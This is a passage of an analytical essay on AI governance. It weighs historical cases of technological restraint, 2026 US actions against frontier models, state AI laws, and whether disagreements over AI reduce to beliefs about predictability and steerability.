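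Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation probably failed in part because governments acted on the danger he described. So a failed forecast can be a sign of successful steering rather than of an unpredictable future. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly limited how many countries had the bomb. The nuclear powers kept theirs, and India, Pakistan and North Korea later built their own. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for limiting how many actors have advanced AI than for persuading its leading developers to stop.

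Biologists briefly paused some of their own research in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most work could resume, with precautions matched to the suspected danger. For some experiments, scientists would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

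This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the scientists acted early and could easily correct their rules. The rules changed how they worked more than they changed the field's direction, and genetically engineered bacteria were producing human insulin within a few years. No catastrophe followed, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that this doesn't show whether the precautions were wise or the scientists were lucky. They knew too little to estimate the danger they had avoided.

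Human reproductive cloning became a practical worry in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, their one success in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The United Nations could not agree on a treaty, mainly because its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

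Barnett and his co-founders attribute this to the lack of any quick advantage, and they are probably right that few people had much to gain. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that research advances easily got around clumsy laws on cloning and stem cells, so the laws may have mattered less than the lack of demand. But many people also thought cloning a person was wrong whatever its effects. Their opposition didn't depend on a forecast or a belief about control, which counts somewhat against the reduction claim as a general account of disputes over technology.

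Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the clearest case of a technology being steered successfully at a late stage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these chemicals would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but world production continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which earlier models had not predicted. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC production.

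The Montreal Protocol allowed its member countries to tighten the schedule for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence improved, and they did. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. So people changed an established industry once they understood how it caused harm, but before they could predict exactly where the harm would appear.

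Governments made solar power cheap by speeding it up. In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a price well above the market rate for 20 years. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, expanded to meet the demand. The world had a little over one gigawatt of solar capacity in 2000 and about 40 in 2010, more than 40% of it in Germany. That is roughly five doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the total fall would be

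1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If only half of those doublings would have happened without subsidies, the cost would have fallen by 43% instead. Supporters correctly predicted that making more panels would make them cheaper, but forecasters repeatedly underestimated by how much. German politicians also hoped to build a lasting solar industry at home, but much of it later collapsed under Chinese competition. They had far more influence over the price of panels than over who made them.

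Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate how much early investment can redirect technology, for example when they claim that wind and solar power could have succeeded much sooner. He also sees two obstacles to Buterin's proposal to speed up safer technologies, which are finding two paths that would both work and predicting which one leads to a better world. Dafoe still thinks the idea is important, and notes that the seatbelt could have been ready before the car. AI safety research attempts something similar.

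### Conditions for restraint

Four conditions recur in the cases where people held a technology back. Solar power differs from these cases because steering it did not require stopping anyone.

| Technology | Few producers | Visible activity | Good substitute | Weak military incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for bomb material | Mostly | For some states, an ally's protection | No |
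| Early genetic engineering | Yes | Mostly, through grants and publications | Safer bacteria | Only partly |
| Human cloning | Yes | Partly | For most purposes | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI | Only at the frontier | Partly | For some uses | No |

The chemicals met all four conditions, and governments went furthest in getting rid of them. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Nuclear weapons do show that people can usefully steer a technology despite a strong military incentive, if the key material is hard to make and the strongest powers want to keep it from others.

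Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and they depend on a small number of chip manufacturers. This gives governments an obvious place to start regulating. But Kapoor and Narayanan noted that rivals can match the leading models within months, so a rule that covers only today's leaders would soon miss some of the most capable systems.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but improved training methods and stolen copies of models are much easier to conceal. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules based on model size or training compute will also miss the most likely military uses, such as cheap weapons that use AI to find targets. This is a good objection to using compute as a general measure of danger, but a weaker objection to using it to guard against superintelligence, if building it takes enormous amounts of compute. Violations of the Montreal Protocol are much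 easier to detect because CFCs leave traces in the air. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, researchers used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

Specialised systems can do some of what people want from AI, such as forecasting the weather or predicting a protein's shape, without being able to run a company. But many investors want a system that can do nearly any job, and no narrower system would replace that. Giving up CFCs required a much smaller sacrifice, because refrigerator owners hardly notice which chemical keeps their food cold.

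Military incentives are probably the greatest difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that states may race because AI could transform both economic and military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls such a race self-defeating, and points out that the case for racing assumes states are rational, want security and understand what superintelligence could do. The incentive to race therefore depends partly on what leaders believe. Nobody could have persuaded a Cold War general that nuclear weapons didn't work, but Yudkowsky and Bengio are trying to change what leaders believe about superintelligence.

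### Which cases people count

Four of these five cases are well known partly because something worked, so a different selection would look worse. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. The treaty had no inspectors, and the work could happen in buildings that looked like ordinary laboratories.

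Maas argues that people usually remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget those that were proposed but never built, such as Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even when its backers gave it up for political or moral reasons.

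Suppose, as an invented example, that governments considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians remember 90% of those built and 20% of those dropped, they will know of 54 that were built and 8 that were dropped. They will conclude that governments drop 13% of the dangerous technologies they consider, when the true figure is 40%.

A list of only cases of restraint can't correct this, because it leaves out the failures. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more analysis. Some are doubtful evidence for steering. He writes that Americans gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries may explain more. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly as well as dangerous, so giving them up was fairly easy.

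The most useful sample would include every technology that offered a large and early military or economic advantage and that a serious coalition tried to stop. Nobody seems to have assembled one, and it would probably be small. *No True Scotland*, also by Maas, warns against shrinking it further by dismissing each awkward case as too old or too unlike the modern world, which would make determinism impossible to refute. Even when both sides accept a case, they may interpret it differently. Maas counts Tokugawa Japan's firearms ban as an example of restraint, while Dafoe counts the end of the ban as evidence that restraint fails.

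Maas thinks history should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but says that AI lacks many of the features that helped in the past. For example, a technology that takes decades to build and earns nothing along the way is easy to abandon, whereas AI companies can sell each new model.

### Two models withdrawn and restored

The events of 2026 are a more direct test of what governments can do. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models. Just Security pointed out that the order disclaimed compulsory licensing and cited no law that would have allowed it.

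On 12 June the government instead used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order did not require a general shutdown. But it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

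The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

OpenAI was next. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both concluded that the voluntary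 order had in practice created a system of compulsory approval. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

These events show that a government can stop an American company's product very quickly without a new law, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so well. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. If a company doesn't know what would make the government intervene, it can't easily design a model to avoid intervention.

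They also show very little about changing the field's course. The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from training new ones. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on some tasks, which gives no sign that the interruption slowed the company. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. If that happened, the government would have changed which country's models people used without making the most capable AI any safer.

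The June order resembled nuclear non-proliferation more than Asilomar in that officials were worried about who had access to a powerful technology. That worry also gives them a reason to want their own country to keep developing it.

### Rules for the whole field

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September.

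A shared deadline reduces one of the problems Dafoe describes, because no company falls behind the other five by paying for an audit. But the accord doesn't bind companies in China, and a signatory can leave. The accord's effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and what happens when they find something wrong.

Three states have gone further by passing laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements for large developers:

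| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. The laws may matter more for the information they produce. In Collingridge's terms, they are an inexpensive way to learn about harms while the technology is still changing, and legislators can amend them.

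None of the three laws restricts what companies may build, unlike the bill to ban superintelligence or the capability limits that some AI companies have proposed. The laws could still change the field indirectly if an audit or incident report persuaded people to support stricter rules. The discovery of the ozone hole had a similar effect on the negotiations over CFCs.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training regardless of what its rivals did. The decision shows how hard it is for one company to do more. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited this decision as one reason.

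The change fits Dafoe's account well, since a company chose restraint and then gave it up under competitive pressure. Some arithmetic supports Anthropic's reasoning. If a rival is three months behind and keeps working, a leader that stops for a year delays the most advanced AI by at most three months, then spends the other nine behind. But Anthropic could have done the same arithmetic when it made the promise, and critics can fairly say that a safety commitment is worth little if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep.

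In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's main training, so competition hasn't removed all of its freedom. But governments and rivals can't plan around a delay that a company can choose or cancel, which makes it much less useful to them than a binding promise. Anthropic could instead promise to pause whenever its main competitors do. It would lose little if they refused, and if several companies made the same promise, each would have less reason to fear stopping.

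## What the two beliefs leave unexplained

Anthropic's employees and its critics often agree about how dangerous AI is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In September 2026 another Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), he granted that his former colleagues understood the risks well, but wrote that they were racing to build extremely powerful AI first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

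So people with similar forecasts have drawn opposite conclusions. If the reduction claim is right, they must still disagree about how predictable or steerable AI is. But some people on opposing sides disagree about other things.

### Who should inherit the future

Suppose Verdon and Soares were both certain that superintelligence would replace humanity unless a treaty prevented it, and that a treaty would work. Soares would want the treaty, and Verdon might well oppose it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon co-wrote, argues that intelligence can spread to the stars only by leaving biological bodies behind. It compares attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and argues that humans would never have emerged if earlier species had feared their own offshoots.

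Part of this disagreement is factual. Verdon and his co-author dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling anything, because they expect conscious ones to outcompete them. Cosmos Institute reports that the philosopher David Chalmers sees a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks language models have no plausible path to consciousness. If an unconscious system replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience the stars, and Verdon would lose something he values. So if he came to expect AI successors to be unconscious, he could oppose them without changing his values. Whether a machine has feelings is a separate question from how predictable or steerable AI is.

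Few people seem to share Verdon's view, and values accounted for only about a ninth of the root disagreements over existential risk in the podcast study. More of the participants probably disagree about how much future people count. The founders of Mechanize stress the people alive today who would die waiting for cures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if everyone who could ever live counts equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

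Two people can agree about the risk of extinction and the effects of a delay but disagree about whether to delay, because they give future people different weight. As an invented example, suppose a ten-year delay would cause 100 million deaths and cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. The lower risk would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, so someone who counts only them should oppose the delay. Someone who also expects 100 billion future people should support it if she gives each of them more than 2% of the weight of a living person.

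However, if the delay cut the risk by more than 1.25 points, both should support it. If it cut the risk by less than about 0.09 points, both should oppose it, even if she counts future people equally. Their values lead to different policies only if the reduction is between those figures, so beliefs about steerability determine whether the difference in values affects which policy each supports.

Shared values can also unite people whose forecasts differ. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The organisations that endorsed it in March 2026 included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. These groups presumably worry about different dangers. Agreeing on a principle is easier than agreeing on a law, though, because a law has to specify who will enforce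 it and how.

### Irreversible loss and the burden of proof

Ball and Bengio nearly share both beliefs but want different policies. Both find the future of AI uncertain and think governments can affect it. Cosmos Institute traces disagreements like theirs to political instinct. Some people put precaution first when a loss would be irreversible, while others trust society to learn through trial and error, with courts making people pay for the harm they cause.

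Both men worry about mistakes that are hard to undo, Bengio about catastrophe and Ball about bad rules. Extinction is far more permanent than a statute, but Ball could reply that bad rules are far more likely. That reply would be an ordinary forecast, so comparing them is not a perfect test.

A cleaner example uses the earlier figures, in which a system is worth 100 if safe and costs 1,000 if catastrophic. With a risk of *p*, building it is worth

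100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

Suppose two people agree that the risk is between 1% and 15%, and that nobody can be more precise. One acts on the midpoint and the other on the worst case.

| Range of risk | Value at the midpoint | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 15% | 12 | −65 |
| 7% to 9% | 12 | 1 |

With the wide range, the first person builds the system and the second refuses. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 7% and 9%, both would build it, even though the midpoint hadn't moved. In this example, predictability affects only the decision of the person who acts on the worst case. A survey that measured beliefs about predictability but not attitudes to uncertainty would not show this difference.

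Until better evidence arrives, whether a project goes ahead depends on who bears the burden of proof. Aguirre would place it on developers, and Andreessen would presumably place it on critics. If the evidence is consistent with any risk from 1% to 15%, developers can't show that the risk is below 2% and critics can't show that it is above 10%, so the project stops under Aguirre's rule and goes ahead under Andreessen's.

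The proof of safety people demand often depends on what they expect to happen. Yudkowsky would hardly demand the same proof from a company making a new phone, because the company could learn from a bad phone and try again. So attitudes to proof partly result from beliefs about AI, and they are a rival explanation for the disagreement only to the extent that those beliefs don't account for them.

### The statement on Anthropic

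On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

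Verdon signed the statement, as did Soares, Yampolskiy, Tegmark, Marcus and Émile Torres, a philosopher and leading critic of accelerationism. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

Aguirre and Verdon distrust Anthropic for different reasons. Aguirre, who also signed, wants the company to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that Verdon fears Anthropic will use safety requirements to shut out competitors. If Anthropic persuaded Congress to pass strict safety rules for every developer, that would probably please Aguirre, but it is what Verdon fears.

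The statement's wording makes this easy to overlook. Signatories condemn Anthropic because it "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Future of Life Institute complains that the company refused to back a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, so a safety advocate can take the phrase to mean rules that are too weak, while Verdon can take it to mean rules that are too strict. Dellinger thinks the statement is vague enough for almost anyone to sign, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found it too strong, even though he agrees that Anthropic seeks power.

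Other critics distrust Anthropic for another reason. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that existing chatbots can do.

The statement is good evidence that trust varies separately from beliefs about predictability and steerability, since people with opposite beliefs distrust the same company. But that shared distrust hasn't brought Verdon and Soares any closer on policy, so it explains little of their dispute. Their difference over whom to trust instead probably matters more. Soares wants governments to enforce a ban. Verdon and his co-author think a hierarchy fails when the people at the top become corrupt, and a worldwide ban would give officials the kind of power they distrust.

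Trust explains much more of the disagreement between the researcher who left Anthropic and the colleagues who stayed. Suppose that somebody will build a dangerous system whatever Anthropic does. The risk is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 30% if any other company does. Without racing, the careful company has a 30% chance of being first, and the overall risk is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24%

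If it races, its chance of being first rises to 60%, but the extra haste adds three points to the risk whoever wins:

0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 33 = 21%

Racing therefore makes everyone slightly safer. But if the company is no more careful than its rivals, racing raises the risk from 30% to 33%. If two employees agree about the technology and the competition but disagree about how careful the company is, one should stay and the other should leave. Anthropic says it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Those safeguards would justify racing only if they also worked on much more capable systems.

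Trust of this kind is a forecast of how well someone will steer, so it could count as part of steerability. Legitimacy falls outside steerability because a person may expect a company to steer AI well and still deny that it has any right to decide for everyone else. Oldenburg and Papyshev found disagreement about legitimacy in the three texts they compared. MIRI looks to coordination between governments, Andreessen looks to markets, and DAIR wants the communities that a technology affects to help design it. DAIR's researchers could object to a project controlled by distant experts even if they expected it to succeed.

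### Beliefs that suit their holders

Hendrycks said that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement on Anthropic but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. If that is true, interests affect what people say in public, and they may also affect what people believe. Someone who earns a living from building AI has a reason to think that nobody can stop it, and someone who wants a treaty has a reason to think that treaties work. The two beliefs would then predict very well which policies people support, but they wouldn't explain why.

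Andreessen makes this kind of accusation against people who warn about AI. Fisher and Severini quote him calling some of them "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Alexander adds that the company leaders who give these warnings were already giving them before they had AI companies.

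This is strong evidence that executives didn't invent the danger to make money. It is much weaker evidence about their beliefs on control, which may have changed as their companies grew. Futurism reported that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument may well be correct, but it also excused a decision that was good for business. The belief that nobody can prevent automation also suits the founders of Mechanize, whose business is automation. Outsiders can't tell in either case whether the belief led to the business decision or the reverse.

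Experiments on topics other than AI show that people can talk themselves into a view. In 2022 the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele published a study of international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side, and an hour of hearing the opposing arguments didn't remove the effect. A debater has far less incentive to believe in her side than an employee with shares in an AI company, although the employee has far more time to notice mistakes.

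Temperament could produce the same pattern without any self-interest. Hinton has said that mood separates optimists from pessimists about AI, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". Cosmos Institute similarly thinks that one temperament tends to produce similar answers to very different questions. If so, a gloomy person might expect disaster and support a pause without either view causing the other. Neither offers measurements, so this is only a plausible suggestion.

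Researchers could test whether working at an AI company leads people to think that nobody can slow AI down. They could survey applicants, survey them again a year later, and compare those who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should begin with similar beliefs, so if only the new employees came to think this, the job probably changed their minds.

The job could change employees' minds by giving them better information, since they see new models before the public does. The second survey should therefore include questions that employees have no special knowledge about, such as whether governments could detect a secret data centre. A change in those answers would point to self-interest or the influence of colleagues. Researchers could also follow employees who leave and sell their shares to see whether their beliefs change back.

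### Other maps of the debate

Thiel's matrix comes closest to the reduction claim. In *Zero to One*, he sorts people by whether they expect the future to be better or worse and whether their view of it is definite or indefinite. Definite optimists think they know how things will improve, so they plan big projects. Indefinite optimists expect improvement without knowing what form it will take, so they keep their options open. Definite pessimists prepare for a decline they think they can foresee, and indefinite pessimists enjoy themselves while they can.

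The matrix records whether someone expects a good or a bad future, which the reduction claim leaves out. But its term "definite" combines knowing what is coming with being able to change it. First Things' *War of Indefinites* describes definite people as those who think they have some control over the future. Vinge was fairly sure that superhuman intelligence was coming and doubted that anyone could stop it, so he is definite in one sense and indefinite in the other. Bengio is the opposite, because he is less sure what is coming but thinks people can change it. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the matrix either, because Thiel's definite pessimist only prepares for the disaster, while Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent it.

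Thiel's lectures contain the same confusion. According to *Peter Thiel's CS183*, a set of notes on them, he imagined starting Facebook 1,000 times under identical conditions. If it succeeded every time, you would conclude that its success was due to skill, and if it succeeded only once, to luck. But it might also succeed every time because conditions in 2004 guaranteed that some site like it would. Repeating history unchanged would show only how predictable it is, so to find out how much the founder could steer it, you would have to change his decisions and keep everything else the same.

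*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) divides experts by what they expect to happen. Believers in "dominance" think the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to overpower all others. Believers in "extinction" expect equally fast progress but think people will lose control of the system. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the world's political and economic order.

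The first two doctrines differ almost only on whether people can control a single system, which supports part of the reduction claim. The third differs from both on how powerful AI will become. This classification also helps explain why countries might conflict over AI. A government that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival, and a rival that expects only ordinary automation would see those measures as unprovoked.

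The two-belief account works less well for individuals. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines and acknowledge that many experts hedge. The account also has no place for Verdon, who could agree with the extinction doctrine that machines will replace humanity but welcome it.

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society because they disagree about how history works. The main questions are whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether new ideas will arrive faster than the obstacles that slow progress. The question about forecasting is close to predictability, but the other two are separate.

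One example is a long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Both accept that a technology grows quickly at first and then levels off, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about when. Past data can't easily settle the timing, because on the standard S-shaped curve, a technology at 1% of its eventual ceiling still grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling. Modis once used such a curve to predict that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

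This helps explain why people with the same data make different forecasts, which the reduction claim isn't meant to explain. But Fisher and Severini deliberately set aside whether AGI would help or harm humanity, so they put Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the same camp, though the two want opposite things.

Beliefs about steerability are more useful when people are arguing about a particular measure. Critics of the American bill to ban superintelligence doubted that a pause would work without other countries taking part. Someone could hold any of the three doctrines, or any theory of history, and still not know whether those critics were right. To judge that, they would need a belief about what the law would achieve, which the other classifications mostly don't cover. Oldenburg and Papyshev do examine how much power each camp thinks people have, along with its values and its picture of a good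 future. But because they studied only one text from each camp, they can show that the camps differ in all these ways, not which difference matters most.

Cosmos Institute's list has the widest scope. It covers how to govern AI under uncertainty, whether AI can be conscious, whether more capable systems will naturally share human values, whether they can produce new explanations, and whether they will replace workers or assist them. It can therefore describe the disagreements between Verdon and Seth about consciousness and between Ball and Bengio about precaution much better than the two beliefs can.

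But a longer list can always sort people into more groups, since two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations of answers and five allow 32. The longer list is a better explanation only if the extra answers help predict which policies people want. Cosmos Institute says that the answers often go together but doesn't measure how closely. If they went together perfectly, a single question could replace all five, and that question might be about temperament instead of foresight or control.
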